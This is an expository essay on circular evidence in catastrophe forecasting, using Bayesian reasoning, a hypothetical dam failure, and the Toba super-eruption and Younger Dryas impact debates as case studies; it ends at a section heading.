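# Circular evidence in forecasts of catastrophe

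## What makes evidence for a catastrophe circular

Evidence for a claim is circular when it counts as evidence only for someone who already believes the claim. Suppose a dam gives way in a wet spring and floods the town below. The town's engineer blames a hidden fault in the foundations. When a reporter asks how she knows the fault was there, she cites the flood. The water has carried the foundations away, so nobody can check. A year later she warns that the same fault probably runs under the other dams in the valley, and when the council asks for proof, she cites the flood again.

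A forecast of catastrophe is a claim about how likely some very large disaster is, how soon it might come or how bad it would be. Nobody has a long record of giant eruptions or asteroid strikes to count, so forecasters work from the traces of old disasters, near misses, the opinions of specialists and the behaviour of systems that resemble the dangerous one. Most of this is ordinary evidence, but some of it already depends on the forecast it is supposed to support, and so adds less than it seems to, or nothing. The two can be hard to tell apart. The engineer's first use of the flood, for example, is not obviously a mistake, because dams do fail from hidden faults and a failed dam is some reason to suspect one.

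### Explanations that rest on the event they explain

An argument is circular when people believe one of its premises only because they already believe its conclusion. In *Circularity*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2020) takes his version of this idea from Richard Whately's nineteenth-century *Elements of Logic*. In that version, a circular argument has a premise that either amounts to the conclusion or that no one would accept without first accepting the conclusion. One of Norton's examples is a religious text that believers hold to be infallible because a passage in the text asserts that it is. This argument gives no reason to believe or reject its conclusion, so the text may still be infallible.

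Explaining an event is different from arguing that it happened. Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) distinguishes two kinds of "why" question. "Why did the dam fail?" assumes the failure and asks for its cause, while "Why should anyone think that there was a fault?" asks for evidence. People confuse the two because the same facts can appear in the answers to both.

Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is the only evidence, or an indispensable part of the only evidence, for something the explanation asserts. Astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the presence of hydrogen, helium or calcium in its atmosphere, since atoms of those elements absorb light at those wavelengths. They may have no other evidence that the elements are there. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, summarized the pattern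 as "H explains E while E justifies H", where H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. Snowshoe tracks across a garden fit this pattern, because a walker on snowshoes explains the tracks, and the tracks are the only reason to think that a walker came by.

The walker produced the tracks, and the tracks support the belief in the walker. This loop is harmless because anyone can see the tracks, so nobody uses the walker to prove that they exist. Doing so would be what Hempel calls "epistemic circularity". Lipton likewise calls it a vicious circle if astronomers infer from the red-shift of a galaxy's light that the galaxy is receding, and then give the recession as their reason for believing in the red-shift.

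The engineer commits no fallacy when she explains the flood by a fault in the dam, since nobody doubts that the flood happened. But suppose a colleague suggests that the dam was sound and record rain overtopped it. She replies that rain can't have been the cause because the foundations were faulty, and her evidence for the fault is that the dam failed. This argument is circular because she infers the fault from the failure, but uses the fault to rule out the explanation that would undermine that inference.

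A self-evidencing explanation can be free of circularity and still be weak, as Hempel granted. In his good examples, no rival explanation remains, meaning no other hypothesis that would also lead one to expect the evidence. The dark lines are strong evidence because accepted physics implies that they appear *only if* the elements are present. In a case he took from the philosopher Michael Scriven, investigators of a collapsed bridge know that only an excessive load, external damage or metal fatigue could have brought it down. They rule out load and damage, and they find signs of fatigue. They can then infer from the collapse that the fatigue was bad enough to cause it, which is the one thing they could not have measured beforehand. The dam engineer has not ruled out two rival explanations, heavy rain and a jammed spillway gate.

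Under Hempel's definition, whether an explanation is self-evidencing depends on what people know when they put it forward. If divers later bring up a block of the foundation with an old crack through it, the engineer's explanation is no longer self-evidencing, even though its wording is the same. The block would be independent evidence, meaning evidence that is collected, dated and interpreted without relying on the hypothesis it is meant to support. It would not be independent if the laboratory dated the crack to before the flood by assuming that a fault had caused the flood.

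### Norton on harmless and harmful circles

Norton thinks that people stop too early when they find a circle, which he calls "a starting point, not an endpoint". He writes that anyone who rejects evidence as circular has to show that the particular circle does damage. He kept this argument in his finished book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), where he also holds that the propositions of a mature science all support one another.

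Norton judges a circle by its effect on the structure around it. Some circles produce contradictions, as when a man says "I am lying". Others, such as begging the question, produce no contradiction but leave the answer open. But many circles belong to structures with exactly one solution. Norton's simplest example is the black and white areas of the yin-yang symbol. The black area equals the white by symmetry, and if the whole figure has an area of 1, the white area is 1 minus the black. Each area depends on the other, but only one-half and one-half satisfy both equations. Without the symmetry, someone might still write that white is 1 minus black and that black is 1 minus white, but these equations state the same fact, so any division of the figure satisfies both.

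Some sciences have settled questions that their early evidence left open. John Dalton, who proposed the atomic theory of chemistry, needed the relative weights of atoms to work out the formula of a compound, and he needed the formulae to work out the weights. His evidence was consistent with water being HO, H2O or HO2. He picked HO, and chemists took more than half a century to break the circle and arrive at H2O.

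Radiocarbon dating is a more relevant example for anyone studying past disasters. The method infers an object's age from how much of its radioactive carbon has decayed, which requires knowing how much it held at the start. Researchers first assumed that the starting level was the same as today's. The resulting dates clashed with those that historians had worked out from other sources, and the researchers concluded that the level had varied over time. They then reconstructed the old levels from objects of historically known age and collected the corrections in a calibration curve. After that, they could check each method against the other. Researchers have to use the same curve for every object of a given age, so a badly dated object still stands out. If they could adjust the curve separately for each object, the agreement between the methods would be circular.

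Both stories ended well because new facts kept coming in, and Norton makes his claim for mature sciences, where this has already happened. He accepts that historians must settle for not knowing when an ancient civilisation's archaeological record has not survived. Most forecasts of catastrophe are closer to that situation than to modern chemistry. Norton's burden of proof seems right for a critic who wants to reject a forecast as false, since circularity doesn't show that it is false. But a critic who only declines to raise a forecast's probability on the strength of circular evidence just has to show that the evidence leaves the answer open.

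### How much one piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that fixes how far new evidence should change a belief, puts numbers on all this. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9: one chance for, nine against. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

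Suppose that surveys of similar dams, made before the flood, found a hidden fault in one out of ten, so the prior probability of a fault is 10%. Suppose also that a flood like this one is twice as probable at a dam with a fault as at a dam without one. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. The flood is therefore modest evidence of a fault, as Hempel and Lipton would allow, but the dam still probably has no fault.

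The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio's denominator, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. For the star this probability is tiny, so the ratio is huge. The logic textbook chapter *Explanatory Arguments* illustrates the same point with Edmond Halley, who used Newton's mechanics to predict a comet for December 1758. Nobody without Newton's theory had reason to expect a comet that month, so its arrival counted heavily in the theory's favour. A correct prediction that the sun would rise the next day would not have supported the theory, because people expected that with or without it.

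The chapter also describes a case in which the weakness is harder to see. Flight instructors noticed that pupils they scolded after a bad landing usually did better next time, while pupils they praised after a good one usually did worse. Unusually bad and unusually good landings both owe a good deal to chance, so a more ordinary landing tends to follow either. The instructors would have seen the same pattern if scolding had no effect, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the pattern barely changes the odds that punishment teaches better than praise.

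That bottom half is also the hard part to estimate, because it covers every rival explanation, including those that nobody has proposed. Davey's *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2023) raises this as a serious difficulty for anyone who claims to have found the best explanation, because the claim seems to involve a comparison with rivals that no one has yet thought of. In the bridge case, investigators could list the possible causes and rule them out. After a strange and ancient disaster, the list is usually incomplete, which makes the favoured explanation look better than it is.

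Double counting is treating one piece of evidence as if it were two or more. It can happen if the engineer writes a report that infers a fault from the flood, a newspaper runs a story that experts suspect a fault, and an insurer's review cites both the report and the story. All three rest on the same flood, but a reader who takes them for separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, will double the odds three times.

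| Times the flood counts | Odds | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Once | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Twice | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Three times | 8 to 9 | 47% |

Nobody has learned anything about the dam between the second row and the last. Seven repetitions would bring the figure to 93%.

Bayes' rule requires the likelihood ratio for a second piece of evidence to take the first as given. Once the reader knows about the engineer's report, the ratio for the newspaper story is the probability of the story given the report and a fault in the dam, divided by its probability given the report and no fault. If the newspaper did no investigating, it would have printed the same story either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of a fault stays at 18%. If the reporter also spoke to a retired foreman who remembered something odd about the concrete, the ratio might be 1.2, which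 would raise the probability to 21%. Partly shared evidence counts in part, and the same holds for the estimates of experts who have all read the same few papers.

A flood can also be counted twice without anyone repeating it. In the example, the surveyors arrived at their 10% before the dam failed. If they had settled on 10% for this dam after hearing about the flood, perhaps because it had worried them, the figure would already reflect the flood, and doubling the odds would count it again. *Explanatory Arguments* guards against this by using the probability that an outcome had before anyone judged the explanation or observed the outcome. That probability is hard to estimate honestly for an event that everyone remembers.

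Some philosophers suspect that explanatory appeal is another way of counting the same evidence twice. A fault would explain the flood so well that it seems more credible for that reason alone. Marc Lange, in *Putting Explanation Back into "Inference to the Best Explanation"*, reports that many philosophers object to this added support, on the grounds that a hypothesis already gets credit for making the evidence probable and should get no more for explaining it. This is still disputed. For the dam, the cautious course is to count the flood once, through the likelihood ratio, and to ask anyone who wants to count it for more where the extra support comes from.

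### From one past event to a future rate

Suppose the divers find the cracked block, and every engineer in the country agrees that a hidden fault brought the dam down. That would all but prove the first half of the engineer's case, but it would add little support to her warning about the other dams.

To forecast a disaster, we need to know more than that the threat caused one before. We also need to know how often the threat arises, how often it does harm when it arises, how bad the harm is, and whether the conditions that made it harmful still hold. Hempel gave the example of paresis, a disease of the nervous system that occurs only in people who have had syphilis. A doctor can trace a patient's paresis to an earlier infection, but only a small share of people with syphilis develop paresis, so the better prediction for any given patient with syphilis is that it won't happen. Hempel compared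 explaining paresis by syphilis to explaining a man's sweepstakes win by the fact that he had bought a ticket.

He uses skin cancer to show what is missing. Strong ultraviolet light causes some cases, but most exposed people stay well. When an exposed patient develops skin cancer, the doctor can conclude that the patient was sensitive to radiation and explain the cancer by exposure and sensitivity together. But as long as the only test for sensitivity is whether cancer develops, the doctor can't use sensitivity to predict cancer. A forecast would require an independent test that identifies sensitive people before they fall ill. Similarly, forecasting the dam failures would require a way to find faulty foundations before they fail.

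The forecast depends heavily on how often a dam with the fault fails. As an invented example, suppose a survey finds the fault in three of the valley's other dams. If such a dam fails on average once in 50 years, the valley can expect a failure about every 17 years. If it fails once in 5,000 years, the valley can expect one about every 1,700 years. The one flood that everybody remembers is compatible with both rates.

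Counting the flood as one failure in a hundred years of records gives an estimated rate of one per century, but that estimate is very uncertain. If failures strike at random with a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 4,000 years to about one in 18. Even that range assumes that the period was chosen without regard to the flood, and people often open the archives because something has gone wrong. When a disaster prompts the study, the records will include at least one disaster whatever the true rate is.

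The same problem affects estimates of severity even more. A single case shows only one level of damage, and people investigated the case because of that damage. Similar faults that caused only a slow leak and a repair bill didn't get press coverage, so the record of what such faults do begins with the worst case.

### Four ways in, and why catastrophes are exposed

Circular evidence gets into forecasts of catastrophe in four ways. First, forecasters infer a threat from a past disaster and then cite the disaster as proof of what the threat can do. Second, authors keep citing an assumed number until readers take it for a finding. Third, forecasters count every outcome as confirmation, even though an outcome can raise a probability only if the opposite outcome would lower it, a rule known as conservation of expected evidence. Fourth, publishing a forecast helps cause the events that later seem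 to confirm it.

None of these is unique to catastrophes, but other fields usually have something to stop them, such as a large number of events. If one road accident in a sample of ten thousand entered the data because of a circular inference, a traffic engineer could delete it and get the same answer. A forecaster with only one flood to study can't delete it without losing all the data. That flood has to serve as the event to be explained, the evidence for its cause and the basis for the rate, so it is very hard to keep track of how many times it has been counted.

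Nobody can run the disaster again, either. *Explanatory Arguments* describes a trial to find out whether vitamin C prevents colds, in which one large group gets the vitamin, another gets a placebo, and neither the subjects nor the people running the trial know which is which. That rules out coincidence, wishful counting and the effects of merely taking part. A valley with a dam has no such control group. Halley's method of testing a theory by making a risky, dated prediction works in principle, but a date two centuries away doesn't help the council, and nobody would be left to check a forecast of human extinction that came true. The remaining evidence is mostly explanation after the fact. The chapter advises more suspicion of explanations that people invent once they know the outcome, for psychological rather than logical reasons, because it is easy to make a story fit data already in hand.

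High stakes then discourage waiting for better evidence, and up to a point that is reasonable. If losing the town would cost a thousand times as much as draining the reservoir above it, and draining would remove the danger, then draining is worth the money at any probability of failure above one in a thousand. The council can therefore act at 18% or at 2%, and doesn't need the engineer's estimate to be right. But the stakes don't change the likelihood ratio. In practice people confuse high stakes with strong evidence, because someone who has argued for draining at 18% has little reason to object when a colleague says 47%. The difference hardly matters for this one reservoir, but it matters a good deal once the council has to divide a budget between dams, landslides and fire, and the dams have the most reports.

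Pressure can also lead people to use circular evidence to deny a danger. A dam's owner, who would have to pay to drain the reservoir, may insist that the hairline cracks in the wall are harmless because the dam is sound, and that the dam is sound because inspectors have found only harmless cracks.

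## The Toba eruption and the supposed near-extinction of humans

About 74,000 years ago, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra produced the largest eruption of the last two million years. Lake Toba now fills the crater. The Toba catastrophe hypothesis holds that sulphur from the eruption dimmed the sun for about six years, and that this "volcanic winter" killed all but a few thousand people. Geologists have confirmed the eruption by identifying its ash in India, the South China Sea and Africa, but they disagree about how much it cooled the climate and how many people it killed.

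### A volcano and a pattern in DNA

In *Volcanic winter and accelerated glaciation following the Toba super-eruption*, Rampino and Self (1992) calculated the climate effects from the eruption itself, without using evidence from human DNA. They estimated that Toba could have thrown about a billion tonnes each of fine ash and sulphur gases to heights of 27 to 37 kilometres. At those heights, the gases turn into droplets of sulphuric acid, which keep reflecting sunlight after the ash has settled. Using a model, they estimated that the hemisphere cooled by 3 to 5 °C at the peak and that the cooling lasted a few years. They also suggested that the eruption sped up a shift towards glacial conditions that had already begun.

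The other line of support is a genetic bottleneck, a sharp fall in a population's size that removes much of its genetic variety. Geneticists look for signs of one by comparing the DNA of living people. DNA gains copying errors at a roughly steady rate, so if two people's lines split *t* generations ago, and each line gains *u* mutations per generation, their DNA differs in about 2*ut* places. In a population that has long stayed the same size, some pairs share a recent ancestor and others a very distant one, so the number of differences varies widely. If the population grew quickly from a small group, most pairs share an ancestor from about the time the growth began, so their counts cluster around one value. Dividing that value by 2*u* gives the number of generations since the growth began. Harpending, Batzer and colleagues (1998), in *Genetic traces of ancient demography*, found this kind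 of pattern, which pointed to an expansion from only several thousand people.

This method dates the population's recovery, not the crash. It also estimates an "effective" population, which is the size of an idealised breeding population with the same genetic variety. In *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*, the anthropologist John Hawks points out that the effective size can be orders of magnitude smaller than the number of people alive. The "few thousand survivors" of popular accounts is therefore an effective size rather than a count of everyone alive.

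Rampino and Self (1993), in *Bottleneck in Human Evolution and the Toba Eruption*, linked the eruption to a human population bottleneck a year after their climate paper, and in 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose built that link into an account of recent human evolution. According to Jacobs, in *Population Bottlenecks and Volcanic Winter*, Ambrose allowed for a bottleneck that ended within decades, lasted 1,000 years, or lasted about 10,000 years. Because these durations differ so much, the hypothesis could fit many different genetic results, so a fit with any one of them is weaker evidence for it.

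### Whether the argument was circular

The proponents argued for the eruption's extraordinary severity without relying on the near-extinction. Inferring the severity from the near-extinction would have been circular, because the severity was meant to explain it. The cooling estimate came first, and Ambrose still argued from physical traces in *Did the super-eruption of Toba cause a human population bottleneck*, a 2003 reply to two critics. He cited the spread of the ash, a sulphur peak six or seven years long in Greenland ice, and a 1 °C cooling of the South China Sea, recorded just above the ash layer.

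His date for the bottleneck is a little less independent of his hypothesis. He took a genetic estimate of 135,000 years for the common ancestor of living people's mitochondrial DNA, which passes down from mothers, and placed the expansion halfway to the present, at about 67,000 years ago. That calculation doesn't involve Toba. But he also argued that the bottleneck must have happened in the ice age before 130,000 years ago or the one after 71,000 years ago, because the climate in between was too mild. This assumes that harsh climate caused the bottleneck, which is part of what his critics dispute.

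One part of the hypothesis was self-evidencing in Hempel's sense. The eruption and the cooling had evidence of their own, but the only evidence that the eruption had killed most of humanity was the bottleneck it was supposed to explain. The hypothesis therefore depended heavily on the match in dates, which Hawks describes as "only a small overlap between enormous confidence limits". Such a match is weak evidence. Suppose that a bottleneck unrelated to Toba was equally likely to have happened at any time in the past 200,000 years. A method that can only place it within a 50,000-year window would include Toba's date by chance about a quarter of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4 in favour of Toba as the cause. A match within a 1,000-year window would have given a ratio of about 200.

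In *The super-eruption of Toba, did it cause a human bottleneck*, Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith also argued that the genetic evidence did not fit a sudden disaster. A disaster should show up as a large population that crashed and then recovered, but the genetic studies seemed to them to show a population that stayed small for a long time and then grew. Ambrose replied that he had never attributed the bottleneck to the six-year volcanic winter alone. He attributed it to three causes spread over 11,500 years, or 550 generations: the volcanic winter, a thousand years of severe cold that it apparently set off, and the glacial period that followed. He accepted that the winter alone could not have greatly affected the genetic structure of human populations.

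The arithmetic supports his argument. A population of *N* breeding individuals loses a fraction 1/(2*N*) of its genetic diversity each generation. If *N* is 2,000, one generation removes 0.025% of the diversity and 550 generations remove about 13%. The bottleneck is therefore very weak evidence for a deadly six-year winter. It can support the Toba hypothesis only if the eruption also caused the centuries of cold.

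That link is weak. Oppenheimer (2002) noted in *Limited global change due to the largest known Quaternary eruption* that the ice cores record a comparable cold spell some time before the eruption. Ambrose replied that critics had relied on graphs that averaged the data over about 400 years, and that at finer resolution the cold spell around Toba was the longest in the 110,000-year record. This is a fair reply about how cold it was, but it doesn't establish that Toba was the cause. In a passage that Hawks quotes, the geoscientist Chad Yost and his colleagues point out that rapid northern cooling began a few hundred years before the eruption. They add that a climate simulation with 900 times the sulphur of the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines did not start a glaciation.

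### Lake mud and old campsites

Glass from Toba has a recognisable chemistry, so a layer of it in lake mud marks the time of the eruption without any assumption about the effects. Researchers can then look for those effects in the mud just above the layer. Christine Lane and colleagues did this in 2013 with cores from Lake Malawi in East Africa. They found no significant dip in temperature, according to History News Network's *Doubt over 'volcanic winter' after super-eruption*. In *Subdecadal phytolith and charcoal records from Lake Malawi, East Africa*, Yost, Jackson and colleagues (2018) examined charcoal and the microscopic silica bodies that plants leave behind. They sampled two cores continuously, with each sample covering eight or nine years, and found no die-off of vegetation except in the mountains.

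A sample that averages nine years could hide a volcanic winter lasting two or three. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, avoided this problem by studying Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where the mud forms yearly layers. Wet months leave a dark band. In the cool, windy dry season, the water mixes more deeply and feeds a bloom of algae, which leaves a pale band. There are hardly any pale bands from the 260 or so years before the eruption, but a thick one lies just above a 0.3-millimetre layer of Toba glass. It marks an unusually cool dry season and is followed by a thin dark band from a poor rainy season. The disturbance lasted no more than about 18 months.

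Park and colleagues estimate that the cooling was no more than 1 °C and probably closer to half a degree. A regional cooling of more than about 2 °C would have mixed the whole lake and left thick, coarse bands. These bands are absent, so they scaled down from that limit. The exact figure depends on their assumption that the chemistry of the mud changes in proportion to temperature, but they could establish the short duration without it by counting the layers.

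The eruption may have affected East Africa only mildly. Rutgers University's *Huge Volcanic Eruption Disrupted Climate but Not Human Evolution* describes simulations in which the eruption severely disrupted the climate in many regions, but early humans escaped the worst. In the simulations with a high sulphur release, cooling of more than 4 °C was almost certain in Asia and North America and almost impossible in most of Africa. Evidence from the African lakes therefore can't rule out a harsh winter elsewhere. But Ambrose's hypothesis is that Toba caused a bottleneck in Africa, so Africa is the right place to test it.

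Archaeologists have also dug through the ash at places where people lived. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people lived in India before and after the eruption. At Pinnacle Point and Vleesbaai on the South African coast, another team found microscopic Toba glass and dated sand grains by when they were last exposed to sunlight. Smithsonian magazine's *Ancient Humans Weathered the Toba Supervolcano Just Fine* reports that occupation there continued and intensified. Ambrose disagreed, arguing that sand above the ash indicated a change of climate and fewer people. The excavators also thought that the climate had shifted, and that the coast, with its rich food supply, had served as a refuge. If so, people would have done well there whether or not others were starving inland, so the South African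 sites reveal little about the total population.

Proponents' best physical evidence comes from India, where the ash fell thickly. An abstract by Martin Williams, Ambrose and others, quoted in Discover's *Apocalypse 73,000 BC*, reports that tree cover declined after the eruption and grassland replaced forest in central India. Park and colleagues caution that the ash itself, rather than any cooling, may have killed the vegetation. Either way it was a disaster for the region, but falling ash could not have starved people in Africa.

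### How much sulphur, and in what size of droplet

Estimates of Toba's sulphur run from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes. Yost and colleagues concluded that climate models, including Rampino and Self's, had used ten to a hundred times too much sulphur dioxide. Current estimates from polar ice are around 200 million tonnes of sulphur, according to Park and colleagues. Nobody has confirmed the source by finding Toba glass in the ice, so researchers identify the most likely sulphate layer by its date, its presence at both poles and its size. Because size is one of the criteria, the layer's size isn't independent evidence of a large sulphur release. Selecting for size would bias the estimate upwards, so it doesn't undermine the downward revision.

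Even a known amount of sulphur would leave the cooling uncertain. McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions*, found that models given similar amounts of sulphur dioxide produced anything from 2 °C of global cooling to more than 8 °C, and traced most of the disagreement to the size of the droplets. They write the relationship as

droplet radius ∝ (mass of sulphur dioxide)^*k*

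where *k* lies between 0 and 1/3. If *k* is 0, extra sulphur makes more droplets of the same size. If *k* is 1/3, all of it lands on existing droplets and makes them fatter. The sunlight that the droplets block is roughly proportional to their mass divided by their radius. An eruption with 100 times Pinatubo's sulphur would therefore block 100 times as much light in the first case, but only about 22 times as much in the second.

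No evidence survives of how large Toba's droplets were. McGraw and colleagues narrowed the range of possible sizes by comparing simulations with tree-ring temperatures after the 1257 eruption of Samalas, another Indonesian volcano. They concluded that global cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5 °C however much sulphur an eruption releases. This limit is tentative because the tree-ring records disagree with one another and Samalas was far smaller than Toba. But the reasoning is not circular, as it would have been if they had inferred from human survival that the droplets were large.

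### Other mammals and whole genomes

Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith had also objected in 2003 that humans were resourceful and lived in many habitats across Africa, so a volcanic winter that nearly wiped them out should have hit more specialised animals at least as hard. Ambrose didn't reject this test, but replied that chimpanzees were the only other species with enough DNA sequences to try it on. He said the population of an eastern subspecies did seem to have expanded around 67,000 years ago, and that it was too early to draw conclusions about other species.

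By 2020 the necessary DNA sequences were available. For the preprint *Testing the Effect of the Toba Volcanic Eruption on Population Sizes*, Torosin, Raff and Hayes (2020) collected mitochondrial DNA from 28 mammal species and counted the differences between pairs of individuals, as geneticists had done for humans. Where the counts fitted a sudden population expansion, they estimated its date and compared it with a range of 66,000 to 76,000 years ago for Toba. Only three of the 28 species showed an expansion that overlapped with that range.

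Comparing the DNA of other animals is a good test because nobody designed the hypothesis to fit it. Ambrose and others had proposed the volcanic winter to explain a pattern in human DNA, so that pattern couldn't also serve as independent evidence for it. But a worldwide winter would have affected many other animals too, and until someone compared their DNA, the result could have supported the hypothesis or counted against it. If 20 species had shown a population expansion at the right time, the hypothesis would have gained a lot of support, although the onset of the ice age would have remained a rival explanation.

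The result isn't decisive, because a single stretch of DNA gives only rough dates, and a population crash too brief to show up in human DNA might not show up in other mammals' DNA either. But rough dates make accidental overlaps more likely, and there were still only three. A brief crash also can't explain the human bottleneck, which requires a long one. A proponent could argue that humans were unusually vulnerable, but would need a reason to think so other than the bottleneck.

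In a passage quoted by Hawks, Yost and colleagues report that newer, whole-genome studies are converging on a date for the bottleneck of about 50,000 years ago, more than 20,000 years after Toba. Geneticists now attribute the bottleneck to a founder effect, in which a small group left Africa with only part of the continent's genetic variety. This requires no mass death. Genetic variety also declines steadily with distance from Africa, a trend that a severe crash in the source population should have disturbed. The African data are less clear, because some reconstructions put the population low point for two Kenyan peoples, the Luhya and the Maasai, at 70,000 to 80,000 years ago. But that low point came at the end of a mild decline that had begun more than 100,000 years earlier. Toba could have contributed to the decline but isn't needed to explain it.

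### Toba as a precedent

Writers on supervolcanoes used Toba as their main precedent. In *Super-eruptions*, a 2003 conference abstract, Rampino warned that the largest eruptions might cause "a severe setback or crash of civilization", and gave Toba's predicted cooling of 3 to 5 °C as the example. That warning depends on the physical estimates, so it weakens as they are lowered. Popular accounts relied more on the population bottleneck. In *Eruption early in human prehistory may have been more whimper than bang*, Wayman described some archaeologists' belief that an apocalypse had "already come and gone", but added that researchers were still checking it.

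Yost and colleagues complained in 2018 that papers kept citing the hypothesis, particularly in their introductory paragraphs. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* (2023), a study of ash layers in a sea-floor core, still mentions near the start of its abstract that the eruption "may have induced a human genetic bottleneck".

Toba can still serve as a precedent for a disaster less severe than near-extinction. Eruptions on this scale do happen, most recently at Taupo in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago, and geologists can estimate their frequency from dated deposits without genetic evidence. Tambora, a much smaller Indonesian eruption, apparently caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, so a super-eruption could plausibly ruin harvests today even if its cooling stayed below 1.5 °C. A forecast of famine on that basis needs evidence about crops, food stocks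 and trade, which the DNA of Stone Age Africans cannot provide. Toba is now slightly reassuring about the risk of extinction, since people with stone tools lived through it in both Africa and India. It is only slightly reassuring because, if an eruption had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it.

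## The Younger Dryas impact and the dispute over circular dating

About 12,850 years ago, as the last ice age was ending, the lands around the North Atlantic turned cold again for some 1,200 years, a period geologists call the Younger Dryas. Within a few thousand years of its start, North America lost its mammoths, mastodons and many other large animals, and people there stopped making the stone spear points known as Clovis. According to the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis, which Richard Firestone and colleagues proposed in 2007, a comet set off the cold and helped cause the other two changes. In the version that proponents have favoured since 2018, a comet at least 100 kilometres wide broke up in space, and its fragments hit the ground or exploded in the air across at least four continents, starting fires. In this account, smoke from the fires blocked the sun, and meltwater poured into the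 Atlantic and weakened the currents that carry heat north.

Meltwater could have done this without a comet. Holliday, Daulton and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)*, point out that Greenland's ice records 26 such cold spells in the past 120,000 years, and that the Younger Dryas is only the latest. Proponents answer that an impact might have triggered this one even if the others had different causes. That is possible, but it makes the cold itself weak evidence for a comet. Nobody has found a crater of the right age either, so the case depends on three kinds of microscopic or chemical marker in a thin layer of sediment known as the Younger Dryas boundary:

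- Platinum is scarce in the Earth's crust and commoner in meteorites. A Greenland ice core shows a rise lasting about 20 years near the start of the cold, and proponents report similar peaks in soils. Volcanoes can also supply platinum.
- Microspherules are tiny beads of material that melted and cooled quickly. Impacts make them, but so do other processes.
- Nanodiamonds are diamond crystals a few millionths of a millimetre across. Critics doubt that proponents have identified or counted them correctly.

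Every marker has a possible source on Earth, so the argument relies on timing. A comet would explain why the same markers appear in many distant places at the same moment. Sweatman, Powell and West (2024), in *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop of the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis*, count 58 sites on at least four continents. (A "Gish gallop" is an attempt to overwhelm an opponent with many weak arguments.) The critics reply that at many of these sites, researchers used the markers themselves to assign the date.

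### Dating a layer by its markers

The clearest example concerns the Carolina Bays, shallow oval basins on the Atlantic coastal plain of the United States. Firestone's team reported a layer with the markers in 15 of them. Holliday and colleagues quote an earlier critique that called the dating of this layer circular. The argument went as follows:

1. At some dated sites, a layer containing the markers is 12,900 years old.
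2. The bays contain a layer with the same markers.
3. The layer in the bays is therefore 12,900 years old as well.
4. The markers therefore arrived in the bays at the same time as everywhere else.

The charge of circularity is correct, because step 3 follows only if the markers all arrived at one time, which is what step 4 is supposed to show. Luminescence dates for the bays range from about 12,000 to 140,000 years. A young layer could still lie inside an old basin, but researchers would have to date the layer itself.

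Kennett, Kennett and colleagues (2015) made a more careful version of the argument. They collected 354 dates from 23 sites and found them consistent with a single event. They proposed the same age for nine more sites that lacked adequate dates, because the same markers peaked there. When critics objected, proponents replied that they had used the markers only to match layers and had never claimed that the nine were definitely boundary sites. But Holliday and colleagues quote the original supplement, which states that a wide range of evidence "indicates that all nine are YDB sites".

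Geologists routinely match layers in this way, as researchers did with the glass from Toba. But that glass came from one known volcano, and nobody has shown that a platinum peak or a microspherule can come from only one event. If the 23 dated sites make a good case, it is reasonable to guess that an undated site with the same markers is the same age, but adding that site to the 23 as further evidence of simultaneity would be double counting. The guess can also be wrong. Another team of proponents assigned the Gainey site in Michigan to the boundary partly because most other sites with the same markers were well dated. Carbon spherules from Gainey turned out to be a few thousand years old at most, and some were modern.

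Researchers can also introduce the same assumption when they reject dates. At Lake Cuitzeo in Mexico, proponents rejected six radiocarbon dates that were in the right order from bottom to top, because the dates were older than their model of the sediment predicted. At Ommen in the Netherlands, charcoal from the marker layer gave an age of about 13,330 years, and proponents suggested that it came from old wood, since the inner wood of a tree may be centuries old when it burns, or that something had disturbed the soil. Either explanation could be true, but old wood can also affect a date that matches the expected age. If researchers look for such problems only in the dates that don't match, the dates they keep will agree whether or not there was a comet.

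### Are the markers unique to impacts?

Martin Sweatman's 2021 review, *The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis*, defended the markers as a group. He wrote that even if each marker has other sources, they "have only ever been found together in the context of a cosmic impact". Holliday and colleagues call this circular too, because the proponents who found the markers together had already decided that the context was an impact.

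Whether the critics are right depends on how proponents treat counterexamples such as the one from Bull Creek, Oklahoma, where researchers reported abundant nanodiamonds in a layer less than 3,000 years old. Sweatman suggested that these might indicate a more recent airburst nearby. If every layer rich in nanodiamonds counts as a possible impact, no discovery could disprove the claim that nanodiamonds occur only with impacts, which makes the claim uninformative. The critics can't rely much on Bull Creek, however, because they also maintain that nobody can reproduce its nanodiamond peaks.

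Their complaint about sampling is more useful. Proponents have claimed that no other layer in sections spanning up to 50,000 years contains the same mix of markers. Holliday and colleagues answer that nobody has sampled all of a continuous 50,000-year section. Their own table shows that proponents usually did test some sediment above and below the boundary. At Gainey in 2007, for example, one of seven samples came from the boundary. A peak at the boundary was therefore not guaranteed, and I would call this thin sampling rather than circular reasoning.

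The way researchers chose the sites is a bigger problem. If they go to places known to have deposits about 12,800 years old, most of the markers they find will be about that age, even if similar markers occur throughout deposits of other ages.

### When the charge is mistaken

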